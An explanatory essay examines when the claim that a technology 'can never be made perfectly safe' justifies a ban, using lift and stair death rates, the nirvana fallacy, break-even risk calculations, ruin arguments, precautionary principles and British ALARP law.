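# When "It Can Never Be Made Perfectly Safe" Is a Good Reason to Ban a Technology

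## The argument and the premise it leaves out

People who want a government to ban a technology often argue that no one can ever make it perfectly safe. Taken literally, this means that the probability of the technology causing the harm in question can never be zero. Versions of this argument appear in disputes over food additives, nuclear power, driverless cars, encrypted messaging, internet voting, mirror bacteria (organisms, not yet built, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life) and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The claim about safety is usually true, but it is also true of bicycles, bread knives and staircases, which hardly anyone wants to ban.

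Written out in full, the argument has three steps:

1. No safeguard can bring the probability of harm from the technology to zero.
2. The law should not permit anything that no one can make free of that harm.
3. So the law should prohibit the technology.

Speakers usually state the first and third steps and leave listeners to supply the second. The first step is a claim about probability, and the third is a claim about what the law should do. A legislature can't infer what to do from the size of a risk alone, whether it is zero or nearly one. It also needs a rule connecting risks to laws. Step 2, which we can call the bridge premise, is that rule. With it, the argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the ban. The remaining question is whether the bridge premise is true.

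### Lifts and stairs

In December 2011 a lift in New York lurched upwards with its doors open and killed a woman who was stepping into it. *Despite Fatal NYC Accident, Elevators Still Safer than Stairs*, Wolchover's report on the accident, gives national figures of about 18 billion passenger trips and 27 deaths a year. These deaths occur even though a typical lift hangs from four to eight times as many cables as it needs and has automatic brakes near the top and bottom of the shaft, electromagnetic brakes, and a shock absorber underneath.

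Adding safeguards to a lift reduces the risk but cannot eliminate it. If three safeguards each fail independently one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. A fourth reduces that to one in a hundred million. So the factual premise holds for lifts, and together with the bridge premise it implies that the law should prohibit them.

If lifts were banned, people would take the stairs. By Wolchover's figures, falls on stairs killed about 1,600 Americans a year, and handrails can't bring that number to zero either. The bridge premise is a general rule about a technology's characteristic harm, so it rules out stairs because people fall down them. A supporter of the lift ban might reply that "that harm" does not arise on stairs, since no staircase has ever crushed anyone against a shaft wall. This is true, but the premise still applies to falls. It would also rule out bungalows,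 because people trip over doorsteps.

The example brings in the alternative to the technology, which the three steps never mention. The alternative is whatever people would use or do if the law banned the technology, and it has risks of its own. The philosopher Hansson (2004) made this point in a short catalogue of ten fallacies common in public debates about risk. *Fallacies of risk* (Curry, 2013) reproduces extracts in which Hansson says that comparing two risks can guide a decision directly only when both belong to alternatives in that decision. Someone deciding about a pesticide should compare it with the other pesticides, or the pesticide-free methods, that could replace it. Hansson adds that people rarely accept a risk by itself. They accept a package of the risk, the benefits that come with it and whatever else bears on the choice.

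### Measuring what remains

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For example, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a safety charity, reports in *The call for safer stairs* that falls on stairs kill more than 700 people a year in the UK, and that building stairs to the existing British Standard cuts falls by about 60 per cent. If every staircase met the standard, and deaths fell in line with falls, the residual risk would be about 280 deaths a year. The charity is campaigning to put the standard into the building regulations, which would make stairs in new homes safer without taking away anyone's stairs. Deaths would fall only gradually, because older staircases would stay as they are.

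A base rate is how often an event happens in a relevant population. For the American lifts it is 27 deaths divided by 18 billion trips, or 1.5 deaths per billion trips. The rate depends on the reference class, meaning the set of past cases counted. *Deaths and injuries involving elevators or escalators* (2006), a US report since superseded by a later version, attributes 14 of the yearly deaths to people working on or near lifts. Without those deaths, the rate for everyone else is roughly 0.7 per billion.

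Wolchover's headline claim that lifts are safer than stairs needs a second base rate. The yearly totals do not supply it because they do not count trips on stairs. At 1,600 deaths a year, stairs would match the lifts' rate per trip if the average American went up or down nine or ten flights a day, which is high but not absurd for somebody with a bedroom upstairs. Stairs look worse if exposure is measured by time. According to *Risky behavior during stair descent for young adults*, people spend under 1 per cent of the waking day on stairs, yet 12 per cent of young adults' falls happen there.

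A ban on lifts, though, should be judged by the risk of the stair trips that would replace lift trips. One lift ride may replace several flights of stairs. Many of the people climbing them would be old, and falls are most often fatal for old people. HSM's *Campaign raises stair safety awareness* cites official UK statistics showing more than 850 deaths from falls on stairs and steps among people aged 65 and over in 2023. So the case for keeping lifts probably holds despite the missing data, though by a smaller margin than 27 against 1,600 suggests.

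### Three meanings of "cannot be made safe"

The first step of the argument is also less uniform than it looks, because people use "impossible" for at least three different situations.

The claim that a technology can never be made perfectly safe sometimes rests on an impossibility result, a proof that no method can achieve a stated goal under stated assumptions. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians proved that no procedure with compass and unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. More money or ingenuity can't change that, but putting two marks on the straightedge makes the task possible, because the proof assumed there were none. Anyone who uses an impossibility result to support a ban therefore has to show that its assumptions fit the technology and that its goal is the kind of safety people care about. This also applies to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's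 claim that no one can fully control advanced AI, which he supports partly with such proofs.

More often "impossible" means unattainable in practice. No theorem rules out a lift that never kills anyone, but cables wear, mechanics get tired, and owners run out of money for maintenance. This kind of impossibility varies in degree and changes over time, so a claim that was true of lifts in 1850 may no longer be true today.

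The remaining possibility is that the technology is safe enough but no one can verify it. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* trials pass without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show by trial alone that a new design of lift kills fewer than 1.5 people per billion trips, its makers would need about 2 billion trips without a death. With a thousand of the new lifts each making 500 trips a day, that would take about eleven years. Engineers can shorten the wait by testing components separately, but they then rely on a theory of how the components fail together. And since 3/*n* never reaches zero, no number of trials can demonstrate perfect safety, even for a perfectly safe device.

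An argument that switches between these meanings can look much stronger than it is, because the proof makes it seem certain while its evidence is about cost or the difficulty of testing.

### What kind of ban

The word "prohibited" in step 3 can also mean several things. A total prohibition on lifts would remove them from every building. A partial one might forbid them for passengers but allow them for freight. A temporary one might stop new installations for two years while inspectors look into a run of accidents. A conditional one ends once someone has shown that the technology meets a stated safety standard. Conditional prohibitions are so common that people forget to call them bans. A new lift, for example, stays shut until an inspector has passed it.

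These measures require very different evidence. A two-year halt gives up two years of use, and a mistaken one is fairly easy to undo. A total ban gives up all the benefits for as long as it lasts, and it also tends to prevent the experience that might have shown it to be unnecessary. Campaigners who have good grounds for a halt or an inspection regime sometimes argue as if they had shown the need for a total ban, and their opponents respond to the case for a total ban and ignore the case for the milder measures.

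The effect of a conditional ban also depends on the standard it sets. No one can achieve or demonstrate zero risk, so a ban that requires either is total even if it is called conditional. A standard of at most one death per billion trips gives makers a target to work toward.

### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

The best-known criticism of measuring real things against perfection comes from economics. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) objected to what he called the "nirvana approach", in which a writer compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one and concludes from the gap that the existing one is inefficient. He preferred a "comparative institution" approach, which compares real arrangements with each other. He was criticizing a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow, which had argued that private firms invest too little in invention and that government or some other body not run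 for profit would therefore have to finance it.

Demsetz named three errors that the nirvana approach is prone to. One, which he called "the grass is always greener," is to infer from the faults of the present arrangement that its replacement would do better. Studying only private firms, for example, can't show whether a government would fund research well. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares this error to a skating judge who watches only one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other. Banning lifts without considering how safe stairs are would be the same mistake.

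The "free lunch" error is to ignore what it would cost to close the gap. Arrow had pointed out that markets lack certain contracts that would let inventors pass their risks to other people. Demsetz replied that the absence of such contracts is no defect if they cost more to run than they are worth. Miners leave some iron ore in the ground because it costs too much to raise, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. Residual risk can likewise cost too much to remove. An important difference for bans is that unmined ore hurts nobody, while residual risk falls on particular people, who may not be the ones who saved the money.

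Demsetz used the phrase "the people could be different" for the mistake of comparing the world with one in which people behave better. Insured people take less care, so insurers leave some risks uncovered. Demsetz treated that carelessness as a cost like any other rather than as a failure. The same mistake with lifts would be to set a standard that can be met only if no mechanic ever skips a step and no passenger ever tries to climb out of a stalled car.

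This argument does not prove that markets are better or that technologies should be left alone. A fair comparison of real alternatives can favour a ban when the alternative to the technology is cheap and much safer. Demsetz went on to compare government with private enterprise, noting that officials dislike risk too. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz's famous paper on property rights, published two years before he criticised the nirvana approach, is a perfect example of it.

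### Why the label does not settle the question

Economists now usually use the term "nirvana fallacy", but applying it to an argument for a ban does not settle whether the ban is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's working definition of a fallacy is an argument that seems better than it really is. The three-step argument fits that definition, because its bridge premise, taken literally, would also forbid stairs. But a bad argument can still have a true conclusion, and a small change to a premise can make the argument good.

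Suppose that lifts killed 27,000 Americans a year instead of 27, and that stairs killed 1,600. Someone could still say, in the same words as before, "lifts can never be made perfectly safe, so ban them." They might supply the missing premise that the law should not permit a device whose residual risk is far above that of its alternative. With that premise the argument is valid and quite possibly right, and the objection that it compares lifts with a perfect ideal no longer applies. Other possible premises concern ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. One can find out which premise a speaker holds by asking whether a risk of one in a trillion would still justify the ban. Most people say no, because they meant that the technology cannot be made safe enough.

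*The Fallacy Fallacy*, an essay in Persuasion by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, makes a similar case against fallacy labels in general. Boudry and two colleagues describe a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. If a fallacy is defined strictly, as an invalid deduction, hardly anyone commits one in real life. If the definition is loosened to fit what people really say, it also covers reasonable arguments. Steven Novella, replying to Boudry on The NESS (2017), accepted that the fork exists but disagreed about what it means for everyday critical thinking. The two positions have similar implications for arguments about bans. The label "nirvana fallacy" can usefully remind people to ask what the alternative is, but it doesn't answer that question.

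In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang finds Demsetz's three errors in proposals for regulating AI. Zhang objects in particular to zero-risk standards, which compare a world containing AI with an imaginary world containing no risk. But Zhang states that the essay disputes only the reasoning behind specific proposals, not their conclusions.

### The opposite error

Opponents of bans also have a bad argument, which is that nothing is perfectly safe, so no ban is justified. It too needs an unstated premise, that the law may prohibit a technology only if other things are free of risk. That premise would prevent the law from banning even a lift with one frayed cable and no brakes. Under both arguments, every risk above zero counts the same, whether it leads to 27 deaths or 27,000.

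Hansson's "sheer size fallacy" is a related but more respectable-looking argument. It holds that because people accept risk X and risk Y is smaller, they should also accept Y. His example is someone told to put up with a chemical because lightning is more dangerous, though nobody is choosing between the two. Wolchover's article compares lifts with stairs, which is useful because people who give up one will use the other. It also notes that American road accidents kill 27 people every six or seven hours. That may calm a nervous passenger, but it is no reason to leave a faulty lift running, because driving is not an alternative to taking a lift.

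Hansson also lists the proof-seeking fallacy, the demand that no one act against a technology until science has proved it dangerous. Scientists have good reason to guard mainly against reporting effects that don't exist. But a regulator who mistakes a highly toxic substance for a harmless one usually does more damage than one who makes the reverse mistake, so Hansson argues that regulators must sometimes act on evidence too weak for a scientific journal. Opponents of a ban who insist on proof of harm are asking for certainty, just like advocates who insist on proof of safety.

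## Premises that could justify a ban when some risk remains

Someone who wants a technology banned because it can never be perfectly safe can usually defend something narrower than the bridge premise. The literature on risk supplies at least five replacements for it. With any one of them in place, a ban can follow even though every technology carries some risk:

1. The law should not permit a technology that could cause ruin, however small the chance.
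2. The law should not permit a technology when an available alternative gives most of its benefit at much less risk.
3. The law should not permit a technology when people will be exposed to it so many times that a disastrous failure is nearly certain.
4. The law should not permit a technology that could do grave harm when nobody can estimate the risk or put an upper limit on it.
5. The law should not permit a technology that puts people at serious risk without their consent.

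Each of these premises needs facts beyond "it can't be made perfectly safe." A little arithmetic shows which facts and how much they matter.

### How small a risk is small enough

Suppose a government has to permit a technology or ban it. If nothing goes wrong, the technology brings a benefit *B*. With probability *p* it fails and causes a loss *L*. If the government bans it, people turn to an alternative that brings a benefit *A*. Permitting the technology is then worth *B* − *pL* on average, and banning it is worth *A*. The two are equal when *p* has the value

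*p*\* = (*B* − *A*) / *L*

Permitting the technology is better on average than banning it only if the risk of failure is below this break-even probability, *p*\*. If the technology is better than the alternative by 5 units, and failure would mean a loss of 1,000 units, *p*\* is 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent. At a risk of 0.1 per cent the average loss is 1 unit, so permitting the technology is better than banning it by 4 units. At 2 per cent the average loss is 20 units, so permitting it is worse by 15. One can run the same calculation for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), with much larger numbers for both the benefit and the loss.

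The decision depends on whether *p* is above or below the low threshold of one in 200, or 0.5 per cent, so proving that *p* can never reach zero does not help to make it. Under the formula, "any risk is too much" would be literally true only if the alternative is at least as good as the technology, which makes the top line zero or less, or if the loss is infinite.

If the alternative can also fail and cause the same loss, the threshold applies to the extra risk that the technology adds. The formula also treats a sure loss of 5 as being as bad as a one-in-200 chance of losing 1,000, but many people don't. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, offers a choice between losing $20 for certain and running a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs slightly less on average, $19.80, yet most people would rather pay the $20, which is why they buy insurance. A government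 with the same preference would set its threshold somewhat below *p*\*.

### What people would use instead

The premise about safer alternatives has a respectable source in the 1998 Wingspread statement on the precautionary principle. That principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, to define it. Their statement, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces, requires anyone applying the principle to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action".

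A better alternative raises *A* in the formula and so lowers the threshold. If the technology's advantage shrinks from 5 units to 0.5, *p*\* drops from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent, and a 0.1 per cent risk is no longer worth taking. So a ban can become justified even though the technology is no more dangerous than before. It can also stop being justified if the alternative turns out to be worse than people thought.

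An advocate who uses this premise has to know what people will actually do after the ban, which may differ from what the advocate wants. Sunstein gives the example of a country that abandons nuclear power and may then burn more coal, which also harms people. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay about technological risk, makes the same point about the anti-nuclear movement. The campaigners did not favour coal, but demand for energy kept growing, so where they delayed reactors, people burned more coal rather than using less electricity. The essay describes the mistake as assuming that society will stop changing if its technology does.

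Bans and safety rules can also shift risk in less obvious ways. Stopping naval exercises to protect whales might leave a navy less prepared. By Sunstein's figures, tightening the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and save between five and about a hundred lives. Spending that much can itself harm health, because the people who pay have less money for other things. Sunstein thinks people overlook such effects because they focus on a single danger.

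Bans don't necessarily make things worse. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* calls the choice a "risk-risk tradeoff" and leaves open which risk is greater in any given case. One commenter who had worked in nuclear regulation replied that anti-nuclear campaigning had also led to the strict rules that make reactors so safe. If so, a campaign that fails to win a ban may still do some good by bringing about stricter safety rules.

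### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, make the best-known case for treating ruin differently from other losses. They usually illustrate the difference with a gambler. If he loses half his money, he can win it back and may have learned something, but if he loses everything, he can't keep playing. Extinction is the equivalent loss for a species.

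They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, so damage that lasts forever counts as infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, and no gain can make up for it because, they say, gains are always finite. In the break-even formula, an infinite *L* brings *p*\* down to zero, and "any risk is too much" becomes true. Weighing harms against benefits then makes no sense, much as in the "categorical" position in Germany's debate about nuclear power.

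Taleb and colleagues would apply this rule only when the harm could spread through a whole system, such as the world's ecology, and would be irreversible. They exempt nuclear power in small quantities, because engineers have studied its dangers thoroughly and an accident damages only one region, but they would apply the rule to large quantities. They also apply it to genetically modified crops, arguing that the plants can spread and interbreed with wild ones, and that almost 90 per cent of American corn was already modified in 2014. Many biologists would dispute that such crops could cause a global disaster, and a reader can accept the rule but reject this application of it. Taleb and colleagues require "scientific near-certainty" of safety rather than perfect safety, and they place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action.

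If ruin counts as an infinite loss, and a ban also carries some tiny chance of ruin, for instance because the technology might have averted a famine or a plague, then both options have an infinite expected loss and cannot be compared on that basis. The claim that gains are always finite is also doubtful. If damage counts as infinite because it lasts forever, a permanent benefit should too, such as a lasting reduction in some other extinction risk. Taleb and colleagues say that some risks are "practically of probability zero", because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That is sensible, but they too then need to say how small a probability must be before one may ignore it.

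Treating ruin as a very large but finite loss avoids most of these problems. If the technology's advantage is still 5 units and ruin would mean losing 10 million, *p*\* is one in 2 million. That is strict enough to rule out many projects. A finite loss also allows a comparison with the ban's own dangers, but it requires someone to estimate *p*.

### "It will fail eventually"

Taleb and colleagues also argue that if it is reasonable to take a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin once, it is reasonable to take it again, and someone who keeps taking such risks will be ruined sooner or later. They conclude that total ruin should be treated as inevitable whenever there is a genuine risk of it.

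The calculation behind this is short. If the chance of failure in a year is *p*, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*. If the years are independent of each other, the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one failure is whatever is left:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the risk of harm is 1 per cent a year, the chance of it happening at least once in a century is about 63 per cent. If the risk is one in ten thousand per exposure, that chance passes 50 per cent after roughly 6,900 exposures.

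But the result depends heavily on the risk staying the same. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each year as engineers find and fix faults. The chance of ever having a failure can't exceed the sum of the yearly risks (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 per cent and so on), which is never more than 2 per cent. The table also shows a slower improvement, in which the risk each year is 1 per cent divided by the number of years so far, so it is 0.5 per cent in year two and 0.1 per cent in year ten.

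| Years of use | 1% every year | 1%, divided by the year's number | 1%, halving every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 6.6% | 2.0% |

A technology is certain to fail eventually if the sum of its yearly risks grows without limit, but it may never fail if the sum levels off. In the middle column, the sum grows without limit, so failure is certain, but the chance that it has happened doesn't reach one half for about 10^30 years, long after the Sun has burned out. The certainty of eventual failure is therefore no reason to ban that technology.

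So anyone who uses this premise has to show that the risk per year won't fall quickly while the technology is in use. That is sometimes easy to show, for example when the number of installations is growing or attackers are improving as fast as defenders. But the claim can also be plainly false, because industries learn from their accidents. If an accident would cause ruin, an industry can't learn from it afterward and has to rely on near misses and tests.

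The risks in different years may not be independent either. Suppose the 1 per cent reflects uncertainty about whether a design has a fatal flaw, and such a flaw would show up in the first year. Then a first year without failure rules out the flaw, so the total risk from the start is 1 per cent however long people use the design.

Near-certain failure is also not enough to justify a ban. American lifts make 18 billion trips a year, with 1.5 deaths per billion trips, so somebody will almost certainly die in a lift accident this year. But each trip also brings a benefit, and if that benefit outweighs the risk on each trip, it does so over all 18 billion. Repetition is an argument for a ban only when a single failure would be ruinous, or at least so bad that no number of years of benefits could make up for it.

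### When nobody can put a number on the risk

All of these calculations need some idea of *p*. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can attach probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) argues that Knight was right and that regulators sometimes face such uncertainty. Applegate's *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* gives a lawyer's version of the premise, describing the principle as restricting technologies with "uncertain but potentially serious" environmental consequences until the uncertainty is largely resolved.

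Often a regulator can decide without knowing the exact probability. If *p*\* is 0.5 per cent and everyone agrees that the true risk is below 0.1 per cent, the regulator doesn't need a more precise figure. In an example from Sunstein, a new technology would cost $500 million and bring benefits of anywhere from $600 million to $500 billion, and nobody can tell which figure is likelier. Banning it would be a mistake, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Uncertainty leaves the decision unsettled only when the range of possible values extends to both sides of the break-even point. In Sunstein's hard case, the benefits are somewhere between nothing and $900 billion, and the costs are in the same range, or far higher if they include human extinction.

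In that situation, some philosophers recommend the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option whose outcomes are worth 7 or 6 and another whose outcomes are worth 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible 15 to avoid a 5 that is hardly worse than a 6.

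The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out in 2006 to say when the rule is reasonable. He asks readers to choose between two options. Under A they will either receive $100 or be shot, and under B they will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If they have no idea how likely the shooting is, most will take B. Gardiner adapted the conditions that make this sensible from John Rawls's theory of justice and called the result the Rawlsian core precautionary principle. It recommends avoiding the worst case when:

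- the decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities;
- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they reject have outcomes that they could not accept;
- the threats they consider are realistic.

Three of these conditions match parts of the break-even formula. Caring little about the extra gain means that *B* − *A* is small, and an unacceptable outcome means that *L* is very large, so *p*\* is tiny. A realistic threat is one whose probability is not tiny. Together, these conditions make it likely that *p* is above *p*\*, even though nobody can say what *p* is. Gardiner's principle is therefore more moderate than it sounds, because a careful person using the formula without knowing *p* would reach the same conclusion.

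The philosopher Greg Bognar drew the harsher conclusion that the principle is redundant. According to the encyclopedia, he argued that treating all outcomes as equally probable and choosing the option with the best average outcome gives the same answers and works in many more cases. The reply is that equal probabilities are invented too. If nobody knows how likely the shooting is, one in two is no better founded than one in fifty, and Sunstein calls the assumption of equal probabilities "essentially arbitrary".

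A more serious difficulty is that the conditions may often fail to hold. In Gardiner's example, people lose only $50 by being careful. But a technology that could cause a catastrophe may also bring very large benefits, and then the condition that people care little about the gain is not met. Sunstein points out that removing the worst case can also eliminate possible "miracles" and create new dangers that nobody can estimate either. The requirement that threats be realistic is also a problem, because calling a threat realistic is already a rough judgement of probability, and probabilities are supposed to be unavailable. Gardiner could answer that people often know something is possible and not far-fetched without being able to give a figure. That seems right, but two sides in a dispute will disagree about what counts as far-fetched.

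Even where the premise holds, the ban should usually be conditional and end when the uncertainty is resolved. Making the developer responsible for showing that a product is safe can resolve the uncertainty sooner. According to the encyclopedia, the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues that firms may prefer not to find out whether their products are dangerous if those products count as safe until someone proves otherwise. The developer should have to prove safety only to a stated standard, since a ban that required proof of zero risk would never end.

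### People who never agreed to the risk

A factory owner who imposes a 1 per cent chance of dying on the neighbours does something wrong, even though a mountaineer may accept the same risk for himself. Adding up harms and benefits hides this difference, because the total is the same whoever is harmed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who object to this, including Hansson, who complains that such sums ignore whether people chose a risk or had it imposed on them. Simon Caney argues that with climate change, the people who create the risk get nearly all the benefit, while much of the danger falls on people in poor countries.

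A rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid most ordinary activities. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and people who cook with gas endanger their neighbours. Lack of consent becomes a plausible reason for a ban when the risk is serious and the people who bear it get little in return and have no say. Even then, someone has to decide on their behalf how much risk is acceptable.

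Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, makes a precise proposal for that decision. Her example is a student choosing between law school and music school. Law offers a 99 per cent chance of a career worth 1 unit, and music a 10 per cent chance of a career worth 10. Failure in either is worth nothing. On average law is worth 0.99 and music 1, so music is slightly better under the standard theory. But Buchak thinks that a reasonable person may give more weight to the bad outcomes. If the student does this by squaring the probability of success, law is worth 0.98 and music only 0.1. Another reasonable person might be more willing to take risks than the standard theory implies, and readily choose music.

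People may take any reasonable attitude to risk when choosing for themselves. When someone chooses for others without knowing their attitude to risk, Buchak's rule is to presume that those others are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Future generations are the clearest case, since nobody can ask them.

In the earlier example, where the advantage is 5 and the loss is 1,000, squaring the probability that all goes well lowers the threshold from 0.5 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. More cautious weightings lower it further. So on this account, lack of consent matters, but the threshold stays above zero. Buchak intends this, and presents the rule as an alternative to the precautionary principle that also counts the burdens of precautions. Those burdens can also fall on people who have not consented to them, such as patients who would gladly have taken the risk of a new drug and did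 not ask for it to be banned.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two easily confused reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is that the probabilities are unknown, and the other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Gardiner relies on the first reason and Buchak on the second, so better data would weaken Gardiner's case for a ban but not Buchak's.

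### Does precaution forbid everything?

Precautionary principles vary widely in strength. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says only that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement goes further, saying that people should take precautions and putting the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity.

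Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle, which he considers truisms, though useful against people who demand proof of harm before acting. He objects to a strong version that requires a government to regulate whenever harm to people or the environment is possible, however thin the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this rule gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Nuclear power carries a possible risk, but so do coal and having too little electricity. People miss this problem, he argues, because they pay attention to a new danger that comes easily to mind and overlook familiar dangers and the benefits they would be giving up.

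This is a decisive objection to the original bridge premise, which also lets any risk above zero count against a technology. It is less clear whether the objection applies to the principles people actually defend. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein attacks a straw man, because most versions apply only to severe threats and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, under which a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. A version that forbids both nuclear reactors and the coal plants that would replace them fails this test, so its user has to raise the level of harm or evidence that triggers it.

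Steel also looked at the historical record, including cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution. In many of them governments had not regulated at all, and where they had, the measures were mostly small and easy to undo, such as an American warning label on products containing saccharin. But delays in dealing with real dangers had often led to serious and lasting harm. This supports leaning towards caution, but it is weaker support for total bans, because the precautions in Steel's sample that did little damage were mild.

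Sunstein has since allowed for a narrower rule. *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive in certain conditions, for instance when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, or when no one can assign probabilities at all. In his 2024 article, he suggests that maximin might lead to a "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", which could call for elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks, and he mentions artificial intelligence as a possible application. He still considers the cost of the precautions. He and Gardiner now disagree more about how often the principle's conditions are met than about the principle itself.

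### Peterson's proof

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson went further than Sunstein by publishing a proof that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing between actions. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out the proof's premises. Peterson divides outcomes into fatal and non-fatal ones, where "fatal" means bad enough to trigger the principle. He then takes a version of the principle that he considers too weak for any supporter to reject: if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently less likely to do so, people should prefer it, provided that the risks are not negligible.

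He combines this with three conditions on rational choice. The two standard ones are that preferences must form a complete and consistent ranking, and that nobody should prefer an act to another that does at least as well whatever happens. The third, his own, which he calls Archimedes, is that if an act's non-fatal prospects get worse, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome will exactly make up for it.

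Peterson proves that the four can't all be true. His version of the precautionary principle conflicts with Archimedes. Suppose an act is changed so that its ordinary prospects are worse but its fatal risk is lower by just enough to compensate. Archimedes implies that the new act is exactly as good as the old one. But if the reduction in fatal risk is large enough to count, the precautionary principle implies that the new act is better.

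Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but disputes its premises. He points out that it requires a full list of possible outcomes, whereas many writers think the precautionary principle matters most when nobody can draw one up. He also argues that supporters of precaution have no reason to accept the Archimedean premise, because their central claim is that ordinary gains can't offset a catastrophe. And he thinks Peterson's version of the principle is poor, since it is based only on the most likely fatal outcome of each act.

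His example for this last point is a leaking nuclear plant. To add figures, suppose one repair method has a 10 per cent chance of killing the crew in one way, and another could kill them in five different ways, each with a 4 per cent chance. Under Peterson's version, the second method is better because 4 is less than 10, but no cautious person would choose it, since its total risk is 20 per cent. Peterson defended the proof in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

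The dispute matters less for arguments about bans than its titles suggest. The Archimedes assumption is that there is always some rate at which people would exchange ordinary benefits for a lower risk of catastrophe, and the break-even formula with a finite loss relies on the same assumption. The proof is therefore a problem for those who refuse any such exchange, as Taleb and colleagues do for ruin, though they can avoid it by openly rejecting the assumption. It does not undermine the case for a ban on the grounds that the risk is above a very low threshold.

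### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law mostly requires people to reduce risks as far as they reasonably can, taking cost into account, rather than to eliminate them. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

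The courts had already interpreted "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground road gave way. Lord Justice Asquith held that the phrase is narrower than "physically possible". The mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

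Suppose that an extra brake would halve a lift's risk of killing someone, from one in 1,000 a year to one in 2,000, and would last for 20 years. Over that time it would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the brake's benefit is worth £20,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a brake that costs £30,000. Under the British rule the owner would probably have to fit it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. If the brake cost £200,000, ten times the benefit, the owner could probably refuse.

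The rule has an upper and a lower limit, and most of the weighing happens between them. The regulator's guidance treats a yearly risk of death above about one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. Below about one in a million, the regulator normally requires no further action. Risk reduction therefore includes a kind of conditional prohibition, under which the owner of a forbidden activity knows what would make it lawful. The stricter limit for the public also reflects some of the concern about consent, because workers at least know about the danger and are paid.

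In ordinary industries this premise is a better guide than the bridge premise, but it has weaknesses in harder cases. It requires a measurable risk. Lifts have a long record of accidents, but a technology that could cause a single catastrophe has none, and an analyst who guesses the risk may give the guess more authority than it deserves. Hansson calls this the tuxedo fallacy, which means treating the real world as if its odds were known, as they are in a casino.

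A firm can also use the rule to justify an activity that nobody should carry out, because the rule requires comparing the cost of each safeguard with its benefit but not comparing the activity with its alternatives. The firm can comply by adding every reasonable safeguard to a product, even if a cheap and much safer substitute exists. Within the upper limit, the more expensive a danger is to reduce, the more of it the firm may leave in place. Opponents of a technology have some reason to be suspicious when its makers would rather discuss how to run it safely than whether to run it.

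Finally, tolerable risks add up. A person who lives near one plant that imposes a yearly risk of death of one in a million has little to worry about, but a hundred such plants would raise that person's risk to the limit of one in 10,000. If a hundred separate projects each carry a one-in-10,000 chance a year of causing a global catastrophe, the combined risk is about 1 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a century, even though each project looks safe by itself. A regulator could cap the total risk and divide it among the projects, but once the cap was reached it would have to refuse any new project, however carefully engineered.

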